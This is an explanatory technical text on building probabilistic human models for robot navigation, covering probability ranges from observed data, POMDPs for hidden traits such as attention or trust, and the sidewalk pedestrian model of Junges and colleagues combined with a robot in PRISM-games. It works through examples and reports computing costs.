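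Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Planning with Linear Temporal Logic Specifications*, combine known probabilities, such as those of a robot's movement errors, with outcomes whose probabilities are left unspecified because they are hard to quantify, such as people's behaviour. In their model, an action leads with a known probability to a set of states, but the states within the set have no assigned probabilities. For example, a robot moves forward correctly with probability 0.8, which may put it in either of two cells, and goes to each of two other cells with probability 0.1.

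Suppose the robot has a 0.8 chance of reaching one of two intended cells and a 0.2 chance of reaching other cells by mistake. Its chance of then completing the task is 0.9 from one intended cell, 0.6 from the other, and 0.5 from the cells it reaches by mistake. The guaranteed chance of completing the task is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.58. The software only has to find the smallest value in each set, which is simpler than searching all the distributions in a general uncertainty set. Yu and colleagues tested their method on a robot moving alone on a hexagonal grid, so their tests cover the computation but not how well the model fits people.

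### Turning observations into ranges

Designers can calculate ranges from counts of what people did. Suilen, Parker and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes*, describe a standard method based on Hoeffding's inequality. The estimate is the observed proportion, and the range extends on each side by

δ = √( ln(2/γ) / (2N) )

where N is the number of observations and γ is the permitted probability that the range misses the true value. Suppose the designer watches 100 people while the robot waits, and 50 leave within one step. In another 100 cases the robot goes while someone is near, and 20 people step in. For 95 per cent confidence in both ranges together, each may have an error rate of 0.025. Then δ = 0.148, which puts leaving between 0.352 and 0.648 and stepping in between 0.052 and 0.348.

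The robot fails only if the person has not left and then steps in, so waiting once guarantees a success probability of 1 − 0.648 × 0.348 = 0.774. If the proportions stayed the same, more observations would have this effect:

| Observations of each kind | δ | Guaranteed success |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.148 | 0.774 |
| 1,000 | 0.047 | 0.865 |
| 10,000 | 0.015 | 0.889 |

Raising the guarantee by the last few hundredths takes many more observations, because halving δ requires four times as many. A stricter confidence level also lowers the guarantee. With 100 observations of each kind, it falls from 0.774 to 0.749 when the confidence level is raised to 99 per cent.

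In this result, 0.774 refers to the robot's attempt to pass, while 95 per cent refers to the data collection. If the designer repeated the data collection many times, the ranges would contain the true values in at least 95 per cent of cases. When the ranges do not contain the true values, the robot may do worse than 0.774, and the calculation gives no limit on how much worse.

A larger model needs a smaller error rate for each range. With 1,000 ranges and 100 observations for each, an overall confidence of 95 per cent gives δ = 0.23. Suilen and colleagues' printed formula divides δ by the number of transitions, which would make the ranges narrower as the model grows. This appears to be a mistake, since the usual correction divides γ instead.

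The main method in their study produces narrower ranges. It starts with a very wide range, gives it the weight of a few observations, and updates both limits as data come in. With their settings, a starting range of 0.0001 to 0.9999 counts as ten observations if the data are consistent with it. After 50 departures in 100 observations, the limits are (10 × 0.0001 + 50)/110 = 0.455 and (10 × 0.9999 + 50)/110 = 0.545. Hoeffding's inequality gives 0.352 to 0.648 for the same data at the error rate used above.

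The narrower range has no comparable guarantee. If the true probability is 0.5, a range calculated this way from 100 observations contains it only about 63 per cent of the time. *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* (2024) likewise notes that the method does not guarantee that the learned ranges contain the true model, though it performs well in experiments.

Suilen and colleagues tested both methods on small simulated problems such as a betting game and aircraft collision avoidance. The narrower ranges led to an optimal policy first in every problem. Policies based on single estimated probabilities were particularly likely to do worse than their calculated value, while those based on ranges usually did at least as well. When the probabilities changed partway through another test, only the updated ranges led to an optimal policy both before and after the change,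 and they adapted faster when the researchers limited the weight of old data. That could be useful when people's habits change, although none of the tests involved people.

In 2014, Sadigh, Driggs-Campbell and colleagues used recordings of human drivers in a simulator for *Data-Driven Probabilistic Modeling and Verification of Human Driver Behavior*. For each situation, they sorted the recorded movements by whether the car stayed in its lane, changed lane or drifted off the road, and used the proportions as probabilities. They then computed the risk of leaving the road on a stretch with two bends, using exact probabilities, probability ranges and likelihood regions.

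The exact probabilities gave the lowest risk, the ranges a much higher one, and the likelihood regions one in between. Sadigh and colleagues concluded that likelihood regions were a good compromise. But all three results came from the same recordings, and we can't tell which was closest to the truth without comparing them with further driving.

Their "confidence level" also runs opposite to normal usage, because a higher level gives a narrower range. At level CL, an observed proportion p becomes the range from CL × p to (2 − CL) × p. A proportion of 0.2 therefore becomes 0.19 to 0.21 at 95 per cent and 0.12 to 0.28 at 60 per cent, however many movements the researchers recorded. The formula for the likelihood regions is reversed in the same way, so a level of 95 per cent selects what statisticians would normally call a 5 per cent confidence region. The comparison between methods is still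 informative, but the results do not hold with 95 per cent confidence in the usual sense.

### Traits the robot cannot see

An average may describe nobody, as with the drone operators who always chose opposite roads, and more observations only narrow the range around that average. Suppose half the people at the doorway are brisk and leave with probability 0.9 per step, and the other half linger and leave with probability 0.1. Observing 10,000 different people for one step each would give a range of about 0.485 to 0.515 for the probability of leaving, which fits neither group. The robot would do better to work out which kind of person it is facing.

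A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is an MDP in which the robot cannot see the whole state. The robot receives observations that depend on the state and uses them to maintain a belief, which is a probability for each possible state. The hidden part can be a person's intention, attention or trust in the robot. The policy bases each action on the belief, or equivalently on everything the robot has done and observed.

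At first, the robot in the doorway gives each kind of person a probability of 0.5. If the person is still there after one step, Bayes' rule gives

P(lingers | still there) = 0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9

The chance that the person leaves in the next step is now 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. In the ordinary MDP, it would still be 0.5.

This can change the best policy. Suppose the robot must not go while someone is near, but can take a detour of five steps. Waiting one more step is worthwhile only if the chance of a clear doorway is above 0.25, because success saves four steps and each wait adds one. With a fixed probability of 0.5, the robot waits until the person leaves, and the model predicts an average of three steps. With the two kinds of people, the same policy actually takes 6.6 steps on average. It is better to wait once and then take the detour if the person is still there,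 which takes four steps on average.

The driver study shows how a robot might obtain evidence about a hidden trait. Sadigh and colleagues had several people drive four simulated courses while a phone app prompted them to answer calls or texts. A Kinect depth camera recorded the positions of their wrists, elbows and shoulders, and the drives produced over an hour of training data. The software grouped the recordings into 50 types of road situation, each with three types of posture, and used them to predict steering over the next 1.2 seconds. For the analysis, the researchers labelled drivers attentive if their posture suggested both hands on the wheel, and distracted if they seemed to be holding a phone or texting. The computed risk of leaving the road was higher when drivers were distracted, by an amount that varied from driver to driver.

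Their model treats the label as known, so it is not a POMDP. But a driver can have both hands on the wheel and still be distracted. A POMDP would treat posture as uncertain evidence. For example, suppose 30 per cent of drivers are distracted, and the camera flags 90 per cent of them but also 20 per cent of attentive drivers. A flagged driver is then distracted with probability 0.27/(0.27 + 0.14) = 0.66. An assistance system could issue a mild warning at that level and wait for more evidence before taking over the steering. Sadigh and colleagues left changes of attention during a manoeuvre to future work. A POMDP can include these changes as transitions between hidden states.

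Trust is more complicated because the robot's own actions affect it. If the robot drops something, the person may trust it less and intervene more often. A good policy may therefore begin with an easy task, both to build trust and to see how the person reacts. The designer needs probabilities for how trust changes and for how people act at each level of trust, but cannot get them by counting cases directly, because trust cannot be observed directly.

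Exact solutions are generally infeasible because the policy has to cover so many possible histories. With two actions and two possible observations, there are 2³¹, or about two billion, deterministic policies for five decisions. For ten decisions, the number has 308 digits. Algorithms can discard many of these without examining them, but the worst-case growth remains. If the task has no deadline, no algorithm can decide for every POMDP whether some policy reaches the goal with more than a given probability. Software therefore typically calculates bounds from a limited selection of beliefs, or searches only for policies with limited memory. The doorway example is easy because there are only two kinds of people and each further wait makes it more likely that the person is the kind who lingers.

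The probabilities in a POMDP can also be given as ranges if they are uncertain. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues place such uncertain POMDPs last in a sequence of increasingly expressive models, but advise designers to choose the model that best suits the application, which may be a simpler one.

A simpler option for the doorway is an interval MDP in which the probability of leaving ranges from 0.1 to 0.9, which covers both kinds of people. Suppose stepping in has its original probability of 0.2, there is no detour, and the robot has six steps. The interval MDP guarantees a success probability of 0.88. The POMDP gives 0.94, the average of 0.88 for people who linger and almost 1 for brisk people. The ordinary MDP with a leaving probability of 0.5 gives 0.99, which is too high for the group as a whole. A designer who wants a guarantee for each person, including those who linger, should use 0.88.

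## Building a human model from recorded behaviour

The ranges in the doorway examples came from counting what people did in one recurring situation. Situations rarely recur on a sidewalk, because a person's next step depends on where the path runs and where obstacles and other objects lie. Junges and colleagues therefore used a more general human model for their sidewalk study. It contains scores for how attractive each movement is when an object lies at a given distance and angle. The scores are not tied to a particular layout, so software can turn them into probabilities for any arrangement of objects, including one where nobody has walked.

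In *Model Checking For Safe Navigation Among Humans*, the version published in 2018, Junges, Jansen and colleagues model a person who follows a path, avoids obstacles and collects litter. The person occupies one cell of a grid and faces one of eight directions. At each step the person moves one cell, either straight ahead or after turning 45 degrees to the left or right. A series of waypoints marks the path, and each waypoint, piece of litter or obstacle disappears from the model once the person has stepped on it.

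### Scores for each movement

The scores are stored in Q-tables, which come from reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. A Q-value is the total reward expected after taking a given action in a given situation, with later rewards counting for less.

The idea of a separate table for each sidewalk task comes from Rothkopf and Ballard (2013), in *Modular inverse reinforcement learning for visuomotor behavior*. They had a simulated walker learn each task separately, with the reward for success set to 1. Each task requires only the distance and direction of one kind of object, which they divided into 121 combinations. Separate tables for three tasks need 363 combinations, whereas one table covering all three would need 121³, or about 1.8 million.

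This saving depends on the assumption that people also treat the tasks separately. In support, Rothkopf and Ballard cite an experiment in which people chose with both hands at once and received a separate reward for each hand. A model that learned separate values for the two hands described their choices better than one that did not. Brain scans were also consistent with separate values, although choosing with two hands is very different from walking down a street.

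The preprint by Junges and colleagues includes part of the obstacle table. If an obstacle is two to three cells away and 15 to 45 degrees to the right, turning left scores 0, going straight −0.67 and turning right −0.32. A person who cared only about this obstacle would therefore be most likely to turn left.

### From scores to probabilities

To work out what the person may do next, the software goes through four steps:

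1. Find the nearest obstacle, the nearest piece of litter and the nearest waypoint.
2. For each of these objects, look up the scores for left, straight and right.
3. Multiply each score by the weight of its task and add up the results for each movement.
4. Turn the three totals into probabilities.

The weights represent how much each task matters to the person. In the preprint's example, the person has a waypoint directly ahead, litter ahead on the left and an obstacle ahead on the right:

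| | Weight | Left | Straight | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle | 0.414 | 0 | −0.67 | −0.32 |
| Litter | 0.215 | 2.5 | 2.4 | 2 |
| Waypoint | 0.369 | 0 | 1.14 | 0 |
| Weighted total | | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.30 |

The total for going straight, for instance, is 0.414 × (−0.67) + 0.215 × 2.4 + 0.369 × 1.14 = 0.66.

The last step uses a function called softmax. If q(m) is the total for movement m, its probability is

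P(m) = e^(q(m)/τ) / Σ e^(q(n)/τ)

where the sum runs over all three movements n. The number τ is the temperature, which sets how random the person's choices are. Near zero, the person almost always makes the movement with the highest total. At a high temperature, all three movements are about equally likely. With τ = 0.075, the person in the example turns left with probability 16 per cent, goes straight with 83 per cent and turns right with 1 per cent. With τ = 0.5, the figures are 35, 44 and 21 per cent.

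Only the differences between totals matter, because adding the same amount to all three leaves the probabilities unchanged. The litter therefore has less influence on this step than its high scores suggest. After weighting, it favours left over right by only 0.11, while the waypoint favours going straight by 0.42. How strongly a task affects behaviour depends on both its weight and how far apart the scores in its table are.

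### Estimating the weights from recorded walks

Inverse reinforcement learning infers the rewards that would explain a person's behaviour. In Rothkopf and Ballard's version, the Q-tables are fixed and only the weights are unknown. The softmax formula gives the probability of each movement the walker made, and the method searches for the weights that maximise the product of these probabilities over the whole recording.

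Suppose the person in the example turned left, and τ is 0.5. The weights in the table give this movement a probability of 35 per cent. Shifting 0.2 of the weight from following the path to collecting litter would raise the probability to 44 per cent, so this step alone would suggest that the person cares more about litter than the table assumes. If the person went straight instead, the original weights would fit better, because they give that movement a probability of 44 per cent, compared with 34 per cent under the shifted weights. A 40-metre walk in Rothkopf and Ballard's simulation provides 300 such steps.

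Rothkopf and Ballard require the weights to add up to 1, because otherwise the method could keep improving the fit by increasing them. The weights therefore express only the relative importance of the tasks, while the temperature represents how consistently a person acts on these priorities. Junges and colleagues vary the temperature in their experiments but do not give a value estimated from real walkers. This is a serious gap, since the same totals gave a left turn a probability of 16 per cent at one temperature and 35 per cent at another.

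Rothkopf and Ballard tested the method on simulated walkers whose true weights they knew. With the better of two variants, the error stayed below 0.15 for almost all the combinations of weights they tried. An error of 0.15 is tolerable for a weight of 0.4 but large for one of 0.2. The estimates were also far from the true weights when there were fewer than about 20 objects along the walkway. The simulated walkers were programmed to choose by weighted scores, so the test doesn't show whether the method works for walkers who choose differently.

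The sidewalk study takes its evidence about people from Mary Hayhoe's laboratory at the University of Texas at Austin. Tong, Zohar and Hayhoe describe the experiment in *Control of gaze while walking*. Students wearing virtual-reality headsets walked across a real room along a curved virtual path, among 12 floating spheres and 12 floating cubes. The researchers told them to follow the path and, on some crossings, also to collect the spheres, avoid the cubes or do both. On those crossings, collecting a sphere set off a fanfare and hitting a cube set off a buzzer.

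*Modeling sensory-motor decisions in natural behavior* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) estimated weights from the walks of 25 students. When the students had all three tasks, the average weights were 0.422 for avoiding, 0.180 for collecting and 0.398 for following the path. These are close to the preprint's 0.414, 0.215 and 0.369, but the two sets are not strictly comparable because Zhang and colleagues calculate scores with a formula instead of looking them up in a table.

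A robot's designer needs weights that remain valid when the tasks or the layout change. To test whether their weights do, Zhang and colleagues predicted the weights for all three tasks together by combining those from walks with only one extra task, either avoiding or collecting. The predicted weights were 0.415, 0.177 and 0.408, almost the same as those estimated directly. This is good evidence that the weights carry over, at least within one virtual room.

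However, the tasks were not completely independent. Tong and colleagues found that students told to avoid the cubes also looked at the spheres more often, about 7.5 times per crossing compared with fewer than 5, and collected slightly more of them. A model that adds up separate scores cannot represent this effect, though here it was small.

The weights also differed clearly between students who had received the same instructions. Using one set of weights for everybody therefore has the same drawback as using averaged probabilities for drone operators. A designer could treat the weights as a hidden trait or compute results for several sets, though this would make the model larger.

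Zhang and colleagues also measured how well their model predicted individual steps on walks that they had not used to estimate the weights. On walks with all three tasks, the predicted direction was wrong by 28 degrees on average, compared with 51 degrees for an older method that does not separate the tasks. On walks with only a path to follow, the model's average error was 18 degrees. Random guessing would give an average error of 90 degrees, so the model's predictions are clearly much better than chance. But neighbouring movements in the sidewalk grid are only 45 degrees apart, so an error of 28 degrees is often enough to confuse one with the next.

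### Ties and missing data as open choices

In the preprint's example, the person stands at (2, 1), facing up the grid. One obstacle is at (3, 3), ahead on the right, and a second is at (0, 2), well to the left. Both are √5 (about 2.24) cells away, so the rule "use the nearest obstacle" does not determine which scores to look up.

The left-hand obstacle barely affects the person, with scores of −0.01 for turning left and 0 for the other movements. The totals for left, straight and right are then 0.53, 0.94 and 0.43, compared with 0.54, 0.66 and 0.30 for the right-hand obstacle. The probability of turning left depends on which of the two obstacles the person attends to:

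| Temperature | Attending to the right-hand obstacle | Attending to the left-hand obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| 0.075 | 16% | 0.5% |
| 0.5 | 35% | 25% |
| 2 | 34% | 32% |

The preprint's feature labels are inconsistent. The obstacles are f5 and f6 in one step of the example and f6 and f7 in the next, and the litter changes from f8 to f9. The printed totals match the scores for f5, f6 and f8, apart from rounding.

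Junges and colleagues represent the tie as an open choice in an MDP. Its parts are as follows:

- A state consists of the person's cell, the direction they are facing, and the set of waypoints, obstacles and pieces of litter that are still present.
- An action is a combination of one nearest obstacle, one nearest piece of litter and one nearest waypoint. The example has two actions, one for each obstacle. If two pieces of litter were tied as well, there would be four.
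- The softmax formula, applied to the totals for that combination, gives the probabilities of the three movements and so of the next states.

A state without ties has only one action, and if no state had a tie, the human model would be a Markov chain. The MDP's actions represent the modeller's ignorance about what the person is attending to, not the choices of a decision-maker in the usual sense. Since the choice between the obstacles may also be random, the probability of turning left at a temperature of 0.075 may be anything from 0.5 to 16 per cent. The two distributions play the same role as the corners of an operating region in the drone study.

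This difference adds up over a walk. In ten such ties in a row, a person who always attended to the right-hand obstacle would have an 83 per cent chance of turning left at least once, compared with 4.5 per cent for a person who always attended to the left-hand one.

Junges and colleagues also describe a rule for removing ties. The software picks the object closest to straight ahead, or the one on the person's left if two are equally close. In the example, it picks the right-hand obstacle, which is 26 degrees from straight ahead, while the other is at 63 degrees. The resulting model is easier to analyse, and joining it with a robot gives an MDP instead of a game. But the 16 per cent now looks like a fact about the person, even though it follows from an arbitrary rule.

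Exact ties are largely a product of the grid, since two real objects are almost never equally far away, according to the preprint. Ties also matter only because the model uses only the nearest object of each type. Zhang and colleagues add up the scores of all the objects in the room, so two equally distant cubes both count and there is no need to choose between them. The nearest-object rule comes from Rothkopf and Ballard and has the advantage of leaving fewer parameters to estimate.

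The recordings suggest that people do not keep to this rule. When the students in Tong and colleagues' experiment looked at a cube, it was the nearest one only about half the time, and the same was true of the spheres. People do not necessarily steer by what they look at, but if they often respond to the second-nearest obstacle, the model should leave the choice open in many more states than those with an exact tie. A result that covers only ties covers less of the real uncertainty than the word "under-specification" may suggest.

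Missing data are the other source of under-specification that Junges and colleagues identify. If few or no recordings cover a situation, its entries in the Q-table are unreliable, and the model can again include several possible sets of scores as separate actions. The sidewalk model includes only ties, so it treats every entry in its tables as exact.

In the example, a change in one score can substantially alter the predicted behaviour. Suppose the score for walking straight towards the right-hand obstacle, taken as −0.67 so far, is known from the data only to lie between −1 and −0.3. At a temperature of 0.075, the probability of turning left would then lie between 2 and 54 per cent. Two actions, one for each end of this range, would cover every value in between. Junges and colleagues say a systematic study of how the results depend on the Q-values would be worthwhile. According to the preprint,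 existing tools for models with unknown parameters could not be used for such a study, because they work with fractions of polynomials and softmax contains exponentials.

### Testing the human model without the robot

Before adding a robot, Junges and colleagues ran the model checker on the human model alone. The test layout was a 20×20 grid with two obstacles, two pieces of litter and seven waypoints, and the modelled person's only task was to follow the waypoints. Describing this person in PRISM's language took 84,000 commands because the description lists the behaviour for every position separately.

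The researchers computed the probability of reaching a target area on the other side, with and without a limit of 30 steps. Because the ties leave some choices open, each probability has a minimum and a maximum over all the ways of settling those choices. The gap between the two shows how much the ties matter for the walk as a whole.

At low temperatures the gap was considerable, so any conclusion from this model has to take the ties into account. From the policies that produce the minimum and maximum, the modeller can also see where on the grid the ties have the most effect, which is where it would help most to learn what people attend to.

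The gap closed as the temperature rose because the obstacle the person attended to had less effect on their movement. The table of left turns shows that at a temperature of 2, the person moves almost at random whichever obstacle they attend to. A narrow gap therefore does not show that the model is accurate, since it can also occur when the person's surroundings have little effect on the predicted movement.

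The probability of arriving at all fell quickly as the temperature rose, partly because a person who moves at random seldom gets across. The Q-tables also contain nothing about the edge of the grid, so the person does nothing to avoid it. The software rules out any movement that leads off the grid, but someone who reaches an outermost cell while facing outwards has no movement left, because straight, left and right all lead outside. Junges and colleagues found that the probability of leaving the grid was substantial in many cases.

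A real pedestrian at the edge of a sidewalk would turn back or step into the road, but the model allows neither. Walks that end there count as failures in the computed probability of arriving, so that probability partly reflects where the modeller drew the boundary. Adding scores for the edge, or a movement for turning round, would address this, but either change would need data.

Most walks that reached the other side took more than 30 steps, although crossing the 20 rows in a straight line takes about 20. At a temperature of 0.05, most arrived within 60 steps. Junges and colleagues conclude that the modelled person follows a wavy line, and they attribute this to how the path is represented. The person is rewarded for reaching a waypoint but not penalised for straying or walking in circles on the way. In Rothkopf and Ballard's original version, the walker earned a reward for being on the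 walkway, so straying meant losing that reward.

This explanation is plausible but may be incomplete. Zhang and colleagues also used waypoints that disappear once visited, yet their simulated walkers, which respond to all the remaining waypoints at once, stayed fairly close to the routes that people took. In the sidewalk model, a person who has just missed a waypoint may still be closest to it and turn back, even if the rest of the path lies ahead. The wandering may therefore come from combining waypoints with the nearest-object rule.

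Junges and colleagues also report unexpected outliers in the Q-tables, which lead to odd behaviour in some layouts. They do not list the outliers, but a Q-table fragment in the preprint, labelled as illustrative, contains a likely candidate. When an obstacle is directly ahead and at most one cell away, going straight scores −0.4, turning left −0.87 and turning right −0.88. With the weight of 0.414 and a temperature of 0.075, a person influenced only by this obstacle would walk into it with probability 87 per cent. Such an entry is easy to miss among hundreds of numbers, and it would be especially misleading in the version of the joint model where the person treats the robot as an obstacle.

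Finally, the model has no memory beyond which objects are still present. A modelled person who has begun to pass an obstacle on the left chooses again at the next step, when the obstacle they attend to can also change. Junges and colleagues describe both the memoryless model and the single temperature as rough estimates, and expect some of the resulting behaviour to contradict experimental observations.

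Later research on walking supports this concern. In *Social wayfinding in virtual reality*, participants had to walk through a crowd and reach the right gate on time. They planned a route at the start and adjusted it as they met obstacles, so their steps served both an overall goal and a changing series of smaller ones. To represent this, the human model's state would have to include the person's current plan, which a robot cannot observe directly.

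Wang, Dogar and Markkula (2025) also use reinforcement learning to build human models. In *Realistic pedestrian-driver interaction modelling using multi-agent RL with human perceptual-motor constraints*, they limit what simulated pedestrians and drivers can see and how they can move. They argue that existing models often overlook such constraints, even though these limits affect how people behave around each other. The sidewalk model, for example, assumes that the person always knows the exact distance to the nearest obstacle, even one directly behind them.

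## Joining person and robot and computing the policy

The human model describes where a person may go but does not include the robot. To compute a policy, the software needs one model in which the person and the robot can both move and can collide. Junges and colleagues combine the model of a person on the sidewalk with a model of a simple robot that can move forward one cell or turn 90 degrees on the spot.

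A state of the joint model combines a state of the human model with the robot's cell and direction and a flag for whose turn it is. In PRISM's language, the person and the robot each have a module with its own rules. In simplified form, a rule for a robot facing up an 8×8 grid might read

`[] turn=0 & rdir=0 & ry<7 -> (ry'=ry+1) & (turn'=1);`

The rule applies only on the robot's turn (`turn=0`). It moves the robot up one row and sets `turn` to 1. The person's rules apply only when `turn=1`, and they set it back to 0.

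Joining the parts multiplies the number of states. On an 11×11 grid with two obstacles, two pieces of litter and three waypoints, the human model has 94,000 states. The robot can be in 121 cells and face four directions, and the flag has two values, so the joint model could have up to 94,000 × 121 × 4 × 2 states, or about 91 million. It has 74 million, presumably because some combinations never occur.

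### Who moves first

In reality, people and robots move at the same time. Junges and colleagues model them as taking turns so that a single action determines each movement, but the order of the turns can affect the guarantee. Suppose a robot and a person meet on a path with two lanes and collide if they pick the same one, and the model doesn't specify which lane the person will pick. The robot can guarantee that they won't collide only if it picks after the person.

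- If the person moves first, the robot sees which lane they took and picks the other. It avoids a collision with probability 1.
- If the robot moves first, the guarantee has to cover a person who then picks the same lane, so the guaranteed probability is 0.
- If both move at once, the robot can toss a coin, which guarantees 0.5.

In the sidewalk study the robot moves first, so it cannot base its action on the person's next movement. This is more pessimistic than simultaneous movement. The effect is milder than in the two-lane example because the second player here only decides which of several equally near objects the person attends to, and chance determines the rest.

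PRISM-games can also solve games with simultaneous moves, but this takes more computation. According to PRISM course slides, the software has to solve a small optimisation problem for every state in every update, and the best policy may need to choose actions at random. When players take turns, the best policies for reaching a goal do not need randomness.

### The max-min update

If the human model has ties, the joint model is a stochastic game. The robot controls the states where it is to move, and the second player settles the ties. Writing V(k, s) again for the best guaranteed probability of reaching the goal from state s in k steps, the update is:

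- V(k, s) = 1 if s is a goal state.
- V(k, s) = 0 if s is a collision, or if k = 0 and s is not a goal state.
- On the robot's turn, V(k, s) = max over actions a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V(k − 1, s′).
- On the person's turn, V(k, s) = min over open choices c of Σ P(s′ | s, c) × V(k − 1, s′).

Robust value iteration also combines a maximum with a minimum, but it takes both in the same state. Here the two alternate from turn to turn, and each turn counts as one step.

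For example, the person with two equally near obstacles turns left with probability 0.16 when attending to the right-hand obstacle and 0.005 when attending to the left-hand one. Suppose the robot can either cut across on the person's left or hold back. Cutting across leads to a collision if the person turns left and otherwise gets the robot to its goal in time. Holding back gets it there in time with probability 0.9.

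| How the software settles the tie | Value of cutting across | Best action |
|---|---|---|
| Against the robot (the game) | 0.84 | Hold back |
| By rule, choosing the right-hand obstacle | 0.84 | Hold back |
| In the robot's favour | 0.995 | Cut across |

The second row uses the tie-breaking rule from the sidewalk study. With a rule like this, no player controls the person's states, so the joint model is an MDP. The third row uses another simplification from the preprint, treating the robot and the second player as a team. This also produces an MDP because a single decision-maker makes all the choices.

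In the example, the rule happens to pick the obstacle that is worse for the robot. If it had picked the other, the robot would cut across with a calculated success probability of 0.995, although the true probability might be only 0.84. In general, the game takes the minimum over all ways of settling the ties, so the MDP, which settles them in only one way, gives a value at least as high as the success probability the game guarantees.

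The order of moves matters, but it makes no difference which player commits to a complete policy first. According to the PRISM slides, the best value the robot can guarantee equals the lowest value the second player can hold it to. The slides also describe games as harder to solve than MDPs in theory. Linear programming solves an MDP in polynomial time but does not carry over to games. In practice, value iteration works well for both.

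### How the person responds to the robot

Junges and colleagues consider two possibilities. In the first, the person does not react to the robot, so the policy cannot rely on the person to step aside. In the second, the person treats the robot as another obstacle and tends to avoid it, and the policy takes this into account.

The researchers had no suitable data on how people avoid a moving robot, so in the second version they assumed that people treat it as if it were standing still. If someone recorded enough encounters to produce a Q-table for moving obstacles, the method could use it unchanged. But treating robot avoidance as a separate task would make the description larger, because the person's rules would have to cover every possible robot position separately.

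Assuming that people ignore the robot does not cover the worst case, because it leaves out people who step aside in the same direction as the robot or stop in front of it to see what it does. In the second version, a nearby robot can make the modelled person disregard a real obstacle slightly further away, because the person responds only to the nearest obstacle. The software could also find a policy in which the robot approaches people to make them turn, which would work only if real people responded in the same way.

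It is not stated which version the published probabilities use. The description of the 11×11 game has 13,179 commands, about as many as the human model alone (13,325). This suggests that the reported model sizes, at least, are for a person who ignores the robot.

### Results on the 8×8 grid

The main results are for an 8×8 grid with two obstacles, two pieces of litter and three waypoints. The robot has two objectives: to reach the other side without a collision within 10 steps, and to do so within 30. Junges and colleagues computed the Pareto curve for these objectives and report two of its policies:

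| | Safe arrival within 10 steps | Safe arrival within 30 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Faster policy | 92% | 93% |
| More patient policy | 90% | 99% |

The faster policy gains almost nothing from the extra 20 steps. In 7 per cent of runs the robot has still not arrived safely after 30 steps, probably in most cases because it has collided with the person. The patient policy would be the better choice for most purposes, because it reduces this to 1 per cent and its success rate at the shorter deadline is only two percentage points lower.

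The shorter deadline of ten steps leaves the robot little time to avoid anyone. If each step is one robot move and the robot starts at one edge facing the opposite edge, it needs seven moves to cross eight rows. Moving over by one column takes three more, because the robot has to turn, move forward and turn back. The robot therefore has just enough time for one such detour.

These percentages come from the joint MDP, not the game, and do not cover every way of settling the ties. The game's guarantee for either deadline could therefore be lower than the best value in the table. Junges and colleagues report computing times for the game but no success probabilities, so the study does not show the size of any gap. It could be large, because the human model alone gave considerably different results at low temperatures depending on how the ties were settled.

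### The cost of the full game

The explicit engine of PRISM-games lists every state individually. On a server with 48 cores and 192 GB of memory, it took this long to build the games:

| Grid | Obstacles, litter, waypoints | States | Time to build |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8×8 | 1, 1, 2 | 2.5 million | 40 minutes |
| 8×8 | 1, 1, 3 | 4.9 million | 1.7 hours |
| 8×8 | 2, 1, 3 | 8.4 million | 4 hours |
| 8×8 | 2, 2, 3 | 16 million | 20 hours |
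| 11×11 | 2, 2, 3 | 74 million | about 200 hours |

Each additional object roughly doubles the number of states, because it can be present or gone. Building time grows even faster, because each object also adds commands to the description. Once the engine had built an 8×8 game, it took only 5 to 35 minutes to find the best policy, and it could check further properties of the same game without rebuilding.

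By the 2018 version, PRISM-games also had a symbolic engine, which stores the model in compressed form. It built every game in the study within 30 seconds, including one with 3.1 billion states. Checking took longer, up to 80 minutes for the 8×8 games and 70 hours for the 11×11 game in the table. The symbolic engine could not output policies, so the researchers obtained them only for games that the explicit engine could build.

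### Why learned probabilities resist compression

The symbolic engine stores a model as a decision diagram. It encodes each transition as a string of bits and finds the transition's probability by following one branch per bit to an end node that contains it. If two branches continue in the same way, the diagram stores the continuation only once. Much of the sidewalk game is repetitive because the robot moves in the same way wherever the person is. The diagram for the 11×11 game with 74 million states has only 191,290 nodes.

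Two end nodes can merge only if their probabilities are exactly equal. The doorway model contains only four different probabilities (0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1). The 11×11 sidewalk game has 13,725 different end nodes because the softmax formula produces slightly different probabilities for almost every arrangement of nearby objects.

Another method, bisimulation, merges states that behave identically. It can merge two states only if they lead to the same groups of states with the same probabilities, so it cannot merge them if the person turns left with probability 0.163 in one and 0.164 in the other. Junges and colleagues found that such techniques barely reduce the size of their models.

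Small probabilities also slow the checking, because value iteration needs many updates before the values settle. In the preprint, the 11×11 model simplified to an MDP took 19 seconds to build but four hours to check, with about 500 updates. The first 100 updates took 40 minutes and gave almost the same policy. A robot with a deadline of 30 steps would need even fewer updates.

Junges and colleagues suggest making the learned model more regular or merging states that are only approximately alike. Rounding every probability to a multiple of 0.05, for instance, would leave at most 21 different values. But it would also turn a 1 per cent chance of turning right into zero, and the policy would not account for that movement. Replacing each probability with a range around its rounded value would avoid this but give a weaker guarantee.

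### What game solvers can handle now

*Symbolic Verification and Strategy Synthesis for Turn-based Stochastic Games* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues, 2022) removed one of the main obstacles with a symbolic algorithm that produces a policy as well as values. After computing the values, the algorithm finds the actions in each state that attain the best value and stores them in another decision diagram. According to the paper's supporting page, PRISM-games now includes an improved version of the engine.

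*Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification* (2024), a comparison of model checkers, includes two games called "safe_nav" with 2.6 million and 17.1 million states. Their name, size parameter of 8 and state counts suggest that they are versions of the smallest and largest 8×8 sidewalk games. On one processor core with 8 GB of memory, the symbolic engine built and solved the smaller game in 16 seconds and the larger one in 111 seconds. Every other tool took at least eight minutes on the smaller game and exceeded the ten-minute limit on the larger one. If these are the sidewalk games, the larger one previously took most of a day.

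The fast results have no guaranteed error bound. Meggendorfer and Weininger (2024), in *Playing Games with your PET*, point out that PRISM-games and another solver, Tempest, can return wrong values because they have no reliable rule for when to stop updating. Their tool, PET2, computes a lower and an upper bound and stops when the two are close enough. A fixed deadline of 10 or 30 steps avoids this problem because the number of updates is known in advance.

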